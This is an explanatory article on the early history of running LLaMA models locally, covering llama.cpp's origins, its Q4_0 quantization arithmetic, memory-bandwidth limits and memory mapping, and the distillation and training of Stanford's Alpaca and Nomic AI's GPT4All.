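# Running distilled chat models locally: llama.cpp, quantization and GPT4All

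## How chat models were reached before March 2023

llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs large language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released it in March 2023, and within weeks the company Nomic AI offered GPT4All, a free chat assistant small enough to run on a laptop with no internet connection. Until then, using a capable chat model had meant sending text to a company's servers and waiting for the answer to come back. The companies had partly chosen this arrangement, and the sheer size of the models had more or less forced the rest.

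### What a model consists of

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model reads the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta AI, 2023) describes LLaMA, the family of models that Gerganov's program first ran, in much the same way.

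The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights. Computers work through an enormous quantity of text and adjust the weights a little each time to make the token that really came next more probable. Running the finished model is called inference, which leaves the weights unchanged and takes far less computation than training. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained their largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 21 days on 2,048 data-centre GPUs (chips that do many multiplications at once). Training produces a single set of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training.

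The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. Take a passage of real text with N tokens, note the probability p that the model gave to each token that did come next, and compute

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position t and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4: on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Perplexity needs no human judges, which makes it a handy check on whether some change has damaged a model, though two models compare fairly only on the same text cut into the same tokens. It is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Touvron and colleagues found that scores on most of the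 benchmarks they tracked rose as perplexity fell during training, but on two of the commonsense tests, SIQA and WinoGrande, the link was weak.

### Why the hardware looked out of reach

Developers usually stored weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model's size in gigabytes is about twice its number of weights in billions. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and therefore takes up about 350 GB.

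The number of weights can be calculated from the network's dimensions. Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023) do this in *FlexGen* for OPT-175B, an open model that Meta built to the same dimensions. Each of its 96 layers has four tables of weights measuring 12,288 by 12,288 and two measuring 12,288 by 49,152, which makes 1.8 billion weights a layer and 174 billion in all. They give the total size as 325 GB, counted in binary gigabytes, and conclude that the model needs at least five Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, put the retail price of such a GPU at $8,000 or more, so five would cost at least $40,000, not including the computer.

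The weights can in principle stay on a cheap disk, but generating a token requires reading all of them. At 3.5 GB a second, reading 350 GB of weights takes 100 seconds per token. Sheng and colleagues processed many prompts together, so that each slow load of weights served all of them. With one 16 GB GPU, 208 GB of ordinary memory and the weights compressed to 4 bits, they generated about one token a second with OPT-175B. That rate was the total across a batch of 144 prompts, which took around 4,000 seconds to produce answers of 32 tokens each. This is fast enough for overnight jobs such as processing a company's archive, but too slow for conversation.

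Inference also needs working memory for the text processed so far, but for a single person at home the obstacle was the weights. By Sheng and colleagues' formula, a 512-token prompt with a 32-token answer adds only about 2.6 GB to the memory needed for a model of this size. A company serving 512 such prompts at once would need 1.2 TB for them, more than three times what the weights take.

### From predicting text to answering requests

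A language model that has had only its first round of training is a poor assistant. When asked a question, it may respond with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on requests paired with good answers. OpenAI's researchers applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), then trained the model further on people's preferences between answers. For ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both user and assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model (OpenAI, 2022). The company also trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests, but admitted that this did not always work. Even brief instruction tuning raised the score of Touvron and colleagues' largest model from 63.4% to 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice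 exam covering dozens of subjects.

Getting the examples is the expensive part of instruction tuning. Distillation avoids this expense by training a smaller model on answers written by an existing one. Later projects followed the approach of Stanford's *Alpaca*, which appeared on 13 March 2023, three days after llama.cpp. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 requests and answers written by people. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it generate more until they had 52,000 requests with answers, which cost less than $500. They then trained the smallest LLaMA model on the collection for three hours on eight A100s, for less than another $100.

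In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and those of text-davinci-003 won 89 times. This near tie, from a model that cost $600 to train, deserves some suspicion because the judges were five of the student authors, the requests were single questions with no follow-up, and Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca made things up more readily than its teacher, text-davinci-003, seemed to. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) later reported average scores on seven reasoning tests of 62.5 for Alpaca, 61.0 for the untuned LLaMA model it was built on, and 75.7 for text-davinci-003. The $600 training seems to have passed on the manner of a good assistant but little of its ability. Alpaca was also confined to research, because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use and OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build competitors.

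LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, made this sort of retraining cheaper still. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. Where the model has a table of weights $W_0$, they use

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

in which B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so that their product has the same shape as $W_0$ but contains far fewer independent numbers. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million weights. If B is 8 columns wide and A is 8 rows high, the two together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and at the end one can add the product into $W_0$ and run the result at the old speed. For GPT-3 the method cut the file that each new variant needs from 350 GB to 35 MB. The saving during training was smaller, from 1.2 TB of GPU memory to 350 GB, because the frozen weights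 still have to be there.

Taori and colleagues do not mention LoRA, but other developers soon used it to repeat their recipe. A LoRA version of Alpaca averaged 62.8 in Anand and colleagues' tests, so using LoRA caused no measurable loss in performance. Developers still use LoRA, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) mentions a growing public stock of ready-made LoRA modules.

### Access through an account

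OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages, and released the full model after seeing no significant misuse, according to its later comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA. It offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an API, which let a developer's program send text to OpenAI's servers and receive text back (OpenAI, 2020). Developers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each program before it could go live. OpenAI said that it wanted the revenue, that the models were too expensive for anyone but larger companies to run, and that it preferred a form of release it could restrict if people used the model to cause harm.

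ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, brought the same arrangement to the general public. Anyone with an OpenAI account could use it free in a web browser, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The model ran on OpenAI's machines, so every prompt and answer passed through them, and the company could filter both.

Willison counted dozens of models with downloadable weights from the preceding few years, but found none that was at once useful, easy to run on his own hardware and open enough to tinker with. Benchmark scores support his complaint. In Touvron and colleagues' comparison, the open GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, scored 33.6% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, and a version of OPT with 30 billion scored 26.1%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

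### LLaMA's release and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Earlier research had sought the best model for a given amount of training compute, and recommended training a model of 10 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues trained small models for longer, because a small model trained this way takes less compute to run than a larger one that performs as well. Their smallest model was still improving after a trillion tokens. The table below compares the four LLaMA models with GPT-3. Sizes assume two bytes per weight, and MMLU scores are from Touvron and colleagues.

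| Model | Weights (billions) | Size at 16 bits (GB) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 | 13 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 | 26 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 | 65 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 | 130 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 350 | 43.9 |

LLaMA-13B beat the 2020 version of GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and Touvron and colleagues could run it on a single V100, an older data-centre GPU. By early 2023, however, OpenAI offered better models, including one that scored 77.4% on MMLU. The LLaMA models that Meta distributed had no instruction tuning, but they were a strong starting point for building an assistant.

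Meta licensed the LLaMA weights for non-commercial research and decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industry laboratories would get a copy. It said this was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Its checks may not have been strict, since The Decoder, in *Meta's LLaMA leak*, relayed numerous Reddit comments that Meta had granted access without much questioning.

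The restriction lasted a week. On 3 March 2023 a torrent of the weights appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan, as Computing reported that month in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent spreads a file directly between the computers of the people downloading it, so there is no central copy to delete. (Press reports from the time rule out the date given by Anand and colleagues, who place the leak less than a week before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March.) Someone filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link there, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta did not deny the leak when reporters asked. It defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and appeared to be sending takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*,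 which called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. On 8 March, Guzman (2023) observed in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that anyone could now download and alter the model, while most of Meta's rivals still gave the public access only through portals and chatbots.

LLaMA was harder to run than to download. On 4 March one early user reported loading the smallest model, LLaMA 7B, in about 22 GB of graphics memory, in a post that gHacks reproduced in *Brace for impact*. The weights alone account for 13 GB of that. The best consumer graphics cards had 24 GB, so an enthusiast with an expensive gaming computer could just about run the 7B model, the weakest of the four. The 65B model needed data-centre equipment, which The Decoder judged too expensive for the average hobbyist. An ordinary laptop could store the files, but its owner had no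 easy way to run the models.

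## March 2023: llama.cpp runs LLaMA on a laptop

Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp on the evening of 10 March 2023, a week after the LLaMA weights leaked. The first version ran only Meta's smallest LLaMA model, on a MacBook's processor, without an Nvidia graphics card or a connection to a server. It could do this mainly because it rounded the weights so that they took up less than a third of their original space.

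### From a hobby library to a working program

In September 2022, Gerganov was writing GGML as a hobby, with no plan to work on language models. GGML is a small C library for arithmetic on tensors, the tables of numbers that hold a neural network's weights. He told the software podcast Changelog in March 2023 that he had been "a non-AI-believer" at the time and had wondered why people wasted so much effort on AI. At the end of September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model with downloadable weights. Gerganov used GGML to write whisper.cpp, a C++ program that runs Whisper. Many people used it, which he put down to luck and good timing.

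Gerganov already had most of the pieces when LLaMA appeared. He later explained how he put them together in a GitHub thread, *What is the meaning of hacked?* (effortprogrammer, 2023), started by a user who had misunderstood a claim that someone "hacked" llama.cpp and asked whether users were in danger. GGML came with an example program for GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights, and an experimental branch of the library could already store weights in 4 bits. LLaMA's design is close to GPT-J's, so Gerganov read Meta's Python code and changed the example to match it. He added some normalization layers and an extra table of weights in each layer, and changed the order of a few operations. He also adapted a script to convert Meta's file to GGML's format. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, was harder to adapt than the model, and he settled for partial support.

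Georgi Gerganov never ran Meta's own program. This saved time, but he could not compare the two programs' intermediate results, so he could judge his own only by reading its output. "This was hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly," he wrote in the first README of llama.cpp (2023). His main goal was to run the model with 4-bit quantization on a MacBook. He had tested only the 7B model, suspected mistakes in the tokenizer and did not know how much quantization harmed the text. He reported that the output began coherently but usually stopped making sense after 30 or 40 tokens.

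He seems to have found the cause of the incoherent text within hours. *Commit Graph* (2023), the record of changes to the code, lists the initial release at 20:56 Sofia time and a correction at 23:46 to the calculation that gives the model each token's position in the text. An error in that calculation could explain why the text went wrong as it grew longer. The same night, Gerganov (2023) revised the README of *llama.cpp*, removing the warning about incoherent text and telling anyone who saw garbage to update. By 11:28 the next morning, the program supported all four sizes of LLaMA.

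### The first runs

In the sample run in Gerganov's README, the 7B model took 54.5 milliseconds per token, or about 18 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The model produced a short recommendation of Star Wars from the prompt "If", but it wrote that newcomers "will be a little confusing" instead of "confused".

Willison had the 7B model running that same night on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, and tried the 13B model the next morning. In his notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, he reports that the prompt "The first man on the moon was" produced Neil Armstrong's correct age, middle initial and landing date. This was partly luck, because llama.cpp picks at random among the more likely tokens. When two other users gave the same model the same prompt, it gave the man's age as 20 in one case and 40 in the other. Willison also asked the 7B model for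 punning names for a coffee shop run by otters. It produced "The Duck and the Truck Café" and a dozen others, none of which mentioned otters. When he asked the 13B model about beavers instead, it ended up repeating the word "beaver".

LLaMA had no instruction tuning, so Willison had to phrase every request as the start of a text for the model to continue, and he found no way to make it summarize anything. It also had not been trained to refuse requests. ChatGPT declined to give him a step-by-step guide to raising the dead, while LLaMA continued from the phrase by describing a witchcraft book that he could not trace.

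On 12 March, Artem Andreenko (miolini, 2023) reported in *Raspberry Pi 4 4GB* that the 7B model also ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer built on one small circuit board. Users added results from other devices to the thread. Willison noted a run on a Pixel 6 phone on 13 March, and Finbarr Timbers gave figures for a Pixel 5 and an M2 MacBook Pro in *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?* (2023).

| Device | Seconds per token | Tokens per second |
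|---|---|---|
| Gerganov's MacBook | 0.055 | 18 |
| M2 MacBook Pro | 0.06 | 16 |
| Samsung S22 Ultra | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Pixel 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, 8 GB | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | 10 | 0.1 |
| Pixel 6 | 26 | 0.04 |
| Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W | 581 | 0.002 |

These one-off reports from users of a program that changed daily make a poor benchmark. The Pixel 6 was 26 times slower than the older Pixel 5, which is hard to explain by hardware. Still, the laptops were faster than everything else by too wide a margin to be chance, and only they were fast enough for conversation.

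The press slightly overstated these results. *You can now run a GPT-3-level AI model on your laptop* (Edwards, 2023) extended the claim in its title to phones and the Raspberry Pi. The claim was fair for laptops, since Willison had run the 13B model, which beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's benchmarks. But on smaller devices, every run whose model was reported used the 7B model, which scored well below GPT-3 on MMLU.

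### Fitting 6.7 billion weights into memory

At 16 bits each, the 6.74 billion weights of LLaMA 7B take up 13.5 GB, which would crowd out nearly everything else on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and would not fit at all on one with 8 GB. The first 4-bit format in llama.cpp used 5 bits per weight once the extra numbers it needed were included, and so the size became

$$6.74 \times 10^9 \times \frac{5}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 4.2\ \text{GB}$$

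In Gerganov's sample run, the program reported a model size of 4,017 MB, which confirms the calculation. These are binary megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes, so the size is 4.21 GB. Willison's notes list the same file as 3.9 GB, measured in binary gigabytes.

The model also needs room for the text so far. For every earlier token, each of the 32 layers keeps two lists of 4,096 numbers, so that the program need not work them out again. The first version of llama.cpp stored these numbers in four bytes each and set aside space for 512 tokens:

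$$2 \times 4096 \times 4 \times 32 \times 512\ \text{bytes} = 0.54\ \text{GB}$$

That brings the total to 4.75 GB, which explains Andreenko's ten seconds per token. His Raspberry Pi had a little under 4 GB of usable memory, so the operating system kept swapping parts of the model out to storage and back. On a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8 GB, everything fitted in memory and the model ran more than nine times as fast.

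### How the first 4-bit format works

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, while the weights of a model vary continuously and some tables hold much larger ones than others. Gerganov's format, Q4_0, deals with this by rounding the weights in blocks of 32 and giving each block a scale of its own. The program finds the weight furthest from zero in the block and divides its size by 7 to get the scale d. It then divides every weight in the block by d and rounds the result to a whole number q, which must lie between −7 and 7. To recover an approximate weight, it multiplies q by d again:

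$$d = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{7}, \qquad q_i = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w_i}{d}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = d\,q_i$$

Suppose a block of 32 weights includes 0.12, −0.35, 0.07 and 0.28, and no weight in it is further from zero than −0.35. The scale is 0.35 / 7 = 0.05. Dividing the four weights by the scale gives 2.4, −7, 1.4 and 5.6, which round to 2, −7, 1 and 6. Multiplying these integers by 0.05 gives 0.10, −0.35, 0.05 and 0.30. The −0.35 is unchanged, and the other three are each off by 0.02. No weight in the block can be off by more than half the scale, here 0.025.

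For storage, llama.cpp adds 8 to each whole number to get rid of the minus signs, so that 2, −7, 1 and 6 become 10, 1, 9 and 14. Each of these fits in four bits, two of them share a byte, and the block's 32 numbers take 16 bytes. The scale goes beside them. If the scale takes s bits, the cost is

$$\text{bits per weight} = 4 + \frac{s}{32}$$

At first llama.cpp stored the scale as a 32-bit number, which took the total to 5 bits per weight, or 20 bytes per block. A 16-bit scale reduces that to 4.5 bits per weight, or 18 bytes per block. The developers switched to the smaller scale on 19 May 2023, in llama.cpp's *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0* (2023). The 7B file shrank from 4.2 to 3.8 GB and its perplexity stayed at 6.1565, so the extra precision in the scale had made no measurable difference. Users had to make or download new files, not long after an earlier change had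 also forced them to requantize.

The blocks are small because one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its scale. If the example block also contained a weight of 3.5, the scale would be 0.5, and the four weights would come back as 0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In a block of 32, a large weight affects only 31 others, whereas a single scale for a whole table could let it affect millions. Smaller blocks would limit the error further but need more scales, so blocks of 16 with a 32-bit scale would take 6 bits per weight.

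The first version also wasted one of its 16 values, since nothing ever rounded to −8. A later llama.cpp change, *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization*, mapped the weight furthest from zero to −8 whatever its sign, using a negative scale when that weight was positive. In the example, the scale falls to 0.35 / 8 = 0.04375, and the weights come back as roughly 0.131, −0.35, 0.088 and 0.263. The average error falls from 0.015 to 0.012. The file did not grow, and old files still worked. The scheme loses a little accuracy in blocks where the two largest weights are nearly equal in size but have opposite signs, because the range stops at 7 on the other side.

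llama.cpp can use the quantized weights without first converting them back to full precision. By May 2023 it also rounded the numbers that the weights are multiplied by, which represent the text, to 8 bits in blocks of 32. Within each block it could then multiply and add small whole numbers, which processors do quickly, and apply the two scales once at the end.

Gerganov said in March that he did not know how the rounding affected the generated text. The May code change includes measurements, shown here with file sizes calculated from the number of weights.

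| Model and format | Bits per weight | Size (GB) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unrounded | 16 | 13.5 | 5.91 |
| 7B, Q8_0 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 5.91 |
| 7B, Q4_0 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 6.16 |
| 13B, unrounded | 16 | 26.0 | 5.25 |
| 13B, Q4_0 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 5.39 |

At 8 bits there is almost no loss. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives a standard approximation in which each extra bit cuts the average squared rounding error about fourfold, so 8-bit rounding should have about 1/256 of the error of 4-bit rounding. At 4 bits, perplexity rises by 4% for the 7B model and 2.5% for the 13B. For someone with limited memory, the most important result is that the 13B model at 4 bits predicts text better than the unrounded 7B model and takes up little more than half the space. Judged by perplexity, rounding a large model is usually better than running a small one unrounded, at least down to 4 bits.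 The developers made these measurements some weeks after the first release, so the March files, which left the value −8 unused, were presumably slightly worse. One user in Andreenko's thread was already calling the method naive, and in June 2023 the project added the more careful k-quants.

### Why memory speed sets the pace

Each layer of the model has its own weights, so for every token the program reads nearly all 6.74 billion of them, except that it needs only one row of the table that turns tokens into numbers. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A processor's built-in cache holds only tens of megabytes, so the program has to fetch the weights from main memory again for each new token.

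The arithmetic takes far less time than the fetching. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) gives the figures for a desktop processor, AMD's Ryzen 7950X, which can read 67 GB a second from memory and perform 2,735 billion operations in that second, or about 40 for every byte. A model at 5 bits per weight needs about three. The processor spends most of its time waiting, and the speed has a ceiling that does not depend on how clever the program is:

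$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Alderson's *local llm speed calculator* uses this rule to estimate the speed of any model on any hardware. Apple's M2 chip, for example, can read 100 GB a second. Its maximum speed with the 4.2 GB file is therefore 100 / 4.2, or about 24 tokens a second, compared with about 7 for the unrounded 13.5 GB file. Quantization made the model small enough to fit and potentially three times as fast. As a conversation grows, the chip must also read the stored numbers for earlier tokens, which lowers the maximum to about 21 tokens a second at the full 512 tokens.

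Actual programs stay below the ceiling. According to *LLM inference speed of light*, llama.cpp reached about 65% of the advertised bandwidth on the main processor of an M2 MacBook Air, which would mean 15 or 16 tokens a second with the 4.2 GB file. Timbers's figure for an M2 MacBook Pro was about 16 tokens a second.

In measurements from May 2023 on the developers' test machine, the unrounded 7B model took 122 milliseconds per token with eight threads (parallel streams of work), the 8-bit version took 67 and the 4-bit version took 43. Dividing the file sizes by these times gives 110, 107 and 88 GB a second, so the time per token was nearly proportional to file size down to 8 bits, but less so at 4. Going from four threads to eight cut the unrounded model's time by only 4%, because the additional threads had to wait for the same memory. It cut the 4-bit model's time by 22%, which suggests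 that unpacking the small numbers had begun to take up a noticeable part of the time.

This also explains why a laptop did so much better than its processor would suggest. In a post that Willison (2023) quoted that August, Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, compared the M2 with Nvidia's A100, the data-centre GPU. The A100 can do roughly 200 times as much arithmetic but reads memory only about 20 times as fast. Memory speed is the limit for a single conversation, so the laptop should be only about 20 times slower. But a company that serves many people can use the spare arithmetic capacity by batching their conversations, as Sheng and colleagues did with prompts. A laptop running one conversation has to read the whole model for every token, so hosted models remained the more efficient use of hardware.

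The table applies the rule to all four LLaMA models at 100 GB a second, for a machine with enough memory to hold them.

| Model | Size at 5 bits per weight (GB) | Size at 4.5 bits per weight (GB) | Ceiling at 5 bits (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 8.1 | 7.3 | 12 |
| LLaMA 33B | 20.3 | 18.3 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA 65B | 40.8 | 36.7 | 2.5 |

Gerganov predicted in the first README that the 65B model would in theory run on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, and the model sizes support his prediction.

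When a model doesn't fit in memory, the rule still applies, but the speed that matters is that of the storage holding the weights. One user's Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, which has half a gigabyte of memory, took 581 seconds per token and 23 hours to write a paragraph about Neil Armstrong. That corresponds to reading the weights at about 7 MB a second, a plausible rate for a memory card under constant swapping.

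### Loading the model without copying it

In its first weeks, llama.cpp was slow to start up. It copied the weights file from disk into memory it had reserved. Operating systems also keep recently read files in spare memory, so the weights were in memory twice, in this file cache and in the program's own copy. When there wasn't room for both, the system dropped the cached file, and the program had to read the weights from disk again the next time it started.

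Memory mapping removes the copy. A program uses the mmap function to have the operating system make a file appear at an address in memory. The system supplies each part of the file only when the program reads it, from the cache if it is there and from the disk otherwise. The cached file stays after the program ends, so the weights are ready for the next start, and several programs can share one copy. Operating systems have long loaded software this way. Justine Tunney (2023), a volunteer on the project, reported in April that memory mapping made LLaMA load 100 times faster and use half as much memory.

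The hundredfold gain depends on the weights already being in the cache. The first time the program starts after the computer is switched on, it still has to read the whole file from disk because, as Tunney pointed out, the model needs every part of it straight away. Mapping removes the second copy of the weights, but the first must still fit in memory for the program to run at a reasonable speed.

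The developers first put mmap behind the standard C++ functions for reading files, but this still copied the data and cut loading time by only 18%. Tunney then wrote a deliberately crude test version that kept the program's entire memory in a mapped file, which showed that loading could be almost instant. A contributor called Slaren noticed that the 7B model could use mapping immediately, since its weights were already in one file and in the right order. The larger models were split into several files, with single tables of weights divided between them. The 65B model, for example, came as eight files of 4.8 GB each. Mapping works only if the data has the same layout on disk as in memory, so Tunney moved the joining of the files from the program to the conversion script, which had to do it only once.

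This required a new file format at the end of March. Many users had deleted Meta's original files to save space, so Tunney also wrote a tool that converted the old llama.cpp files directly. The format kept changing until GGUF replaced it in August 2023. The program still commonly maps model files into memory.

### Why plain C and C++ helped it spread

Willison (2026) recalled that Meta's own code for LLaMA required an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia's CUDA software, PyTorch (a large Python toolkit for neural networks) and a PyTorch extension called FairScale. Most laptops have no Nvidia GPU, and each additional piece of software can fail to install or clash with another version. llama.cpp needed only a compiler, which turns source code into a program. A user downloaded a few hundred kilobytes of code, typed "make" and had a program that ran on the main processor.

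Users still needed Python to convert Meta's file, and this step caused problems that llama.cpp otherwise avoided. Willison had to install PyTorch, which was not yet available for the newest version of Python, so he went back to an older one. In Andreenko's thread, a user ran out of memory converting the file on a Raspberry Pi, so they converted it on a Mac and copied the result over. A converted file worked on any machine that could run llama.cpp, so one person could do the conversion and share the 4 GB result. *Open-source AI on low powered devices* (2023) describes PyTorch as a poor fit for an Android phone and llama.cpp as compact and easy to set up.

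Although llama.cpp was written in plain C/C++, it needed special instructions to run fast. These differ between families of processors, and the first version supported 4-bit models only on Apple's chips. Within days, a change that relied on a newer instruction broke the program on the Raspberry Pi 4, whose processor lacks it. One Pi owner, posting as Ronsor, restored the older code and then got the 8 GB machine to about one token a second. A slightly later README, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, already lists support for AVX2, the equivalent instructions on most Intel and AMD processors. In it, Gerganov described the project as educational, asked readers not to judge the models by his implementation, and said he expected other people to contribute most new features.

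Volunteers did come, and they could read the whole program, which was only a few thousand lines long. Its MIT licence let anyone reuse it, including in commercial products (though Meta's licence still covered the weights). A contributor known as oKatanaaa did most of the work on memory mapping for Windows, which lacks mmap but has similar functions. By 5 April, less than four weeks after the release, 19,000 GitHub users had starred the project. Gerganov had meanwhile connected LLaMA to whisper.cpp and to the speech command built into macOS, and could hold a spoken conversation with his computer offline.

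## March to August 2023: GPT4All and its training on GPT-3.5-turbo answers

Nomic AI, which makes software for exploring large collections of text, turned LLaMA into a chat assistant by repeating Stanford's Alpaca method with about eight times as many examples. By 29 March it was offering the resulting model, GPT4All, as a download of about 4 GB with a program to run it.

Openness was part of GPT4All's appeal. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Schmidt (2023) criticised the company in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* for publishing 98 pages about the model and nothing about its training data. Schmidt, who worked on GPT4All, argued that training data shapes a model's biases, so people who know nothing about the data cannot judge where not to use the model. Six days later the GPT4All developers began collecting data, and they published all of it, including answers they never used, along with their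 code and weights. But nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-3.5-turbo had been trained on, so anyone studying GPT4All could trace its behaviour back only to GPT-3.5-turbo's answers.

### Collecting a million answers

Between 20 and 26 March, Anand and colleagues sent roughly a million prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, through OpenAI's API and saved the answers. They took the prompts from three public collections. One was unified_chip2, a set of general requests from a larger collection by the non-profit LAION. Another was a random sample of questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help. The rest came from P3, which turns older language-processing datasets into prompts by putting each item into a template. The answers cost about $500, or a twentieth of a cent each, compared with nearly a cent for each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

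More than half of these answers never reached the model.

| Stage | Prompt-answer pairs |
|---|---|
| Collected | about 1,000,000 |
| After removing failed and malformed answers | 806,199 |
| After removing everything from P3 | 437,605 |

The developers made the cuts with Atlas, a Nomic AI product. Atlas converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and then plots every text as a dot on a flat map. Near-identical answers form dense clusters, which a person can spot and delete together. The P3 prompts formed the most conspicuous clusters because GPT-3.5-turbo answered many of them with a single word, and a model trained on those pairs would probably have learned to give very short answers. Anand and colleagues dropped all 368,594 remaining P3 pairs, 46% of the pairs they had left.

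In an early README, Anand and colleagues advertised an assistant trained with "~800k GPT-3.5-Turbo Generations". Willison repeated the figure of 800,000 examples, but the released model was trained on a little over half that number.

### Four days of training runs

The developers tuned LLaMA 7B with LoRA. The project took about four days and $800 in GPU rental, most of it spent on runs they did not release. The final run took eight hours on eight A100s, and repeating it would cost about $100.

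Nomic AI's *Training Trials and Tribulations of gpt4all* describes how the earlier runs failed. The developers trained the first model on about 700,000 examples, including P3. After answering a request, the model kept answering it again. Training examples differ in length, so developers pad the short ones with a filler token, and here they had used the token that marks the end of an answer. Training normally ignores filler, so the model had most likely never learned to stop.

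For the second run, they gave the filler its own token, and the model stopped properly. But they had accidentally trained it on all the data twice, and had added an end marker even to answers they had cut off at 1,024 tokens. They fixed both mistakes in the third run, but the answers were slightly worse, perhaps because the model saw each example only once. For the release, they removed P3 and trained on the remaining data four times. According to the log, three passes had given the lowest perplexity and the best samples, and they published that version too. They also tried training all of LLaMA's weights, but the model deteriorated during the second pass.

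In one example from the log, the developers asked untuned LLaMA and the first tuned model for a Python script that reverses a string. Untuned LLaMA repeated "The string should be reversed in place" over and over. The tuned model wrote a working, neatly formatted script and explained each step, but its explanation gave the reverse of "hello world" as "olleh dna hwl" instead of "dlrow olleh".

### The download

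GPT4All removed most of the setup work that llama.cpp required. Users downloaded a 3.9 GB 4-bit model file, put it in a folder and typed one command. Anand and colleagues supplied compiled programs for Windows, Linux, and Intel and Apple silicon Macs, so users didn't need a compiler or Python, or have to convert Meta's file. The team referred people with other hardware to its modified copy of llama.cpp. Willison called GPT4All the easiest way at the time to run a LLaMA-based chatbot on one's own computer.

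According to the README, the unrounded model performed "much better" in the developers' informal comparisons, but it needed 16 GB of memory and a GPU. The llama.cpp developers later found that 4-bit rounding raised perplexity only slightly, which would suggest a smaller difference. Perplexity may not capture all the damage from rounding, or the GPT4All developers may have compared too few answers to tell.

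Users of the GPU version had to find their own copy of LLaMA, because Nomic AI said it was unable to distribute one and offered only its LoRA weights. The 4-bit download, however, almost certainly contained Meta's weights, slightly altered and then rounded. The file was 3.9 GB, which, if measured in binary gigabytes, is exactly the size of the whole of LLaMA 7B in llama.cpp's first 4-bit format. LoRA weights alone would take up a tiny fraction of that.

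### Two licences in the way

Like Alpaca, GPT4All was subject to Meta's non-commercial licence for LLaMA and OpenAI's ban on building competitors, so Anand and colleagues released the model and its data for research only. Meta's licence applied to the LLaMA weights, which were in every copy of GPT4All. OpenAI's terms were an agreement with its own customers, so it was less clear what they meant for someone who had only downloaded the published answers.

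Many people in the project's online forum wanted a model they could use commercially, so in April Nomic AI trained GPT4All-J on GPT-J, the older open model whose code Gerganov had adapted for LLaMA. GPT-J's Apache 2 licence allows commercial use. *GPT4All-J*, by Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, describes a training set expanded to about 800,000 examples. The original assistant had tended to discuss how it would write a poem instead of writing one, so they added creative requests. They made these by filling in blanks, as in the word game Mad Libs, to ask for a certain kind of story about some noun in the style of some person. Their experiments cost about $5,000 in GPU time, and the final run cost $200.

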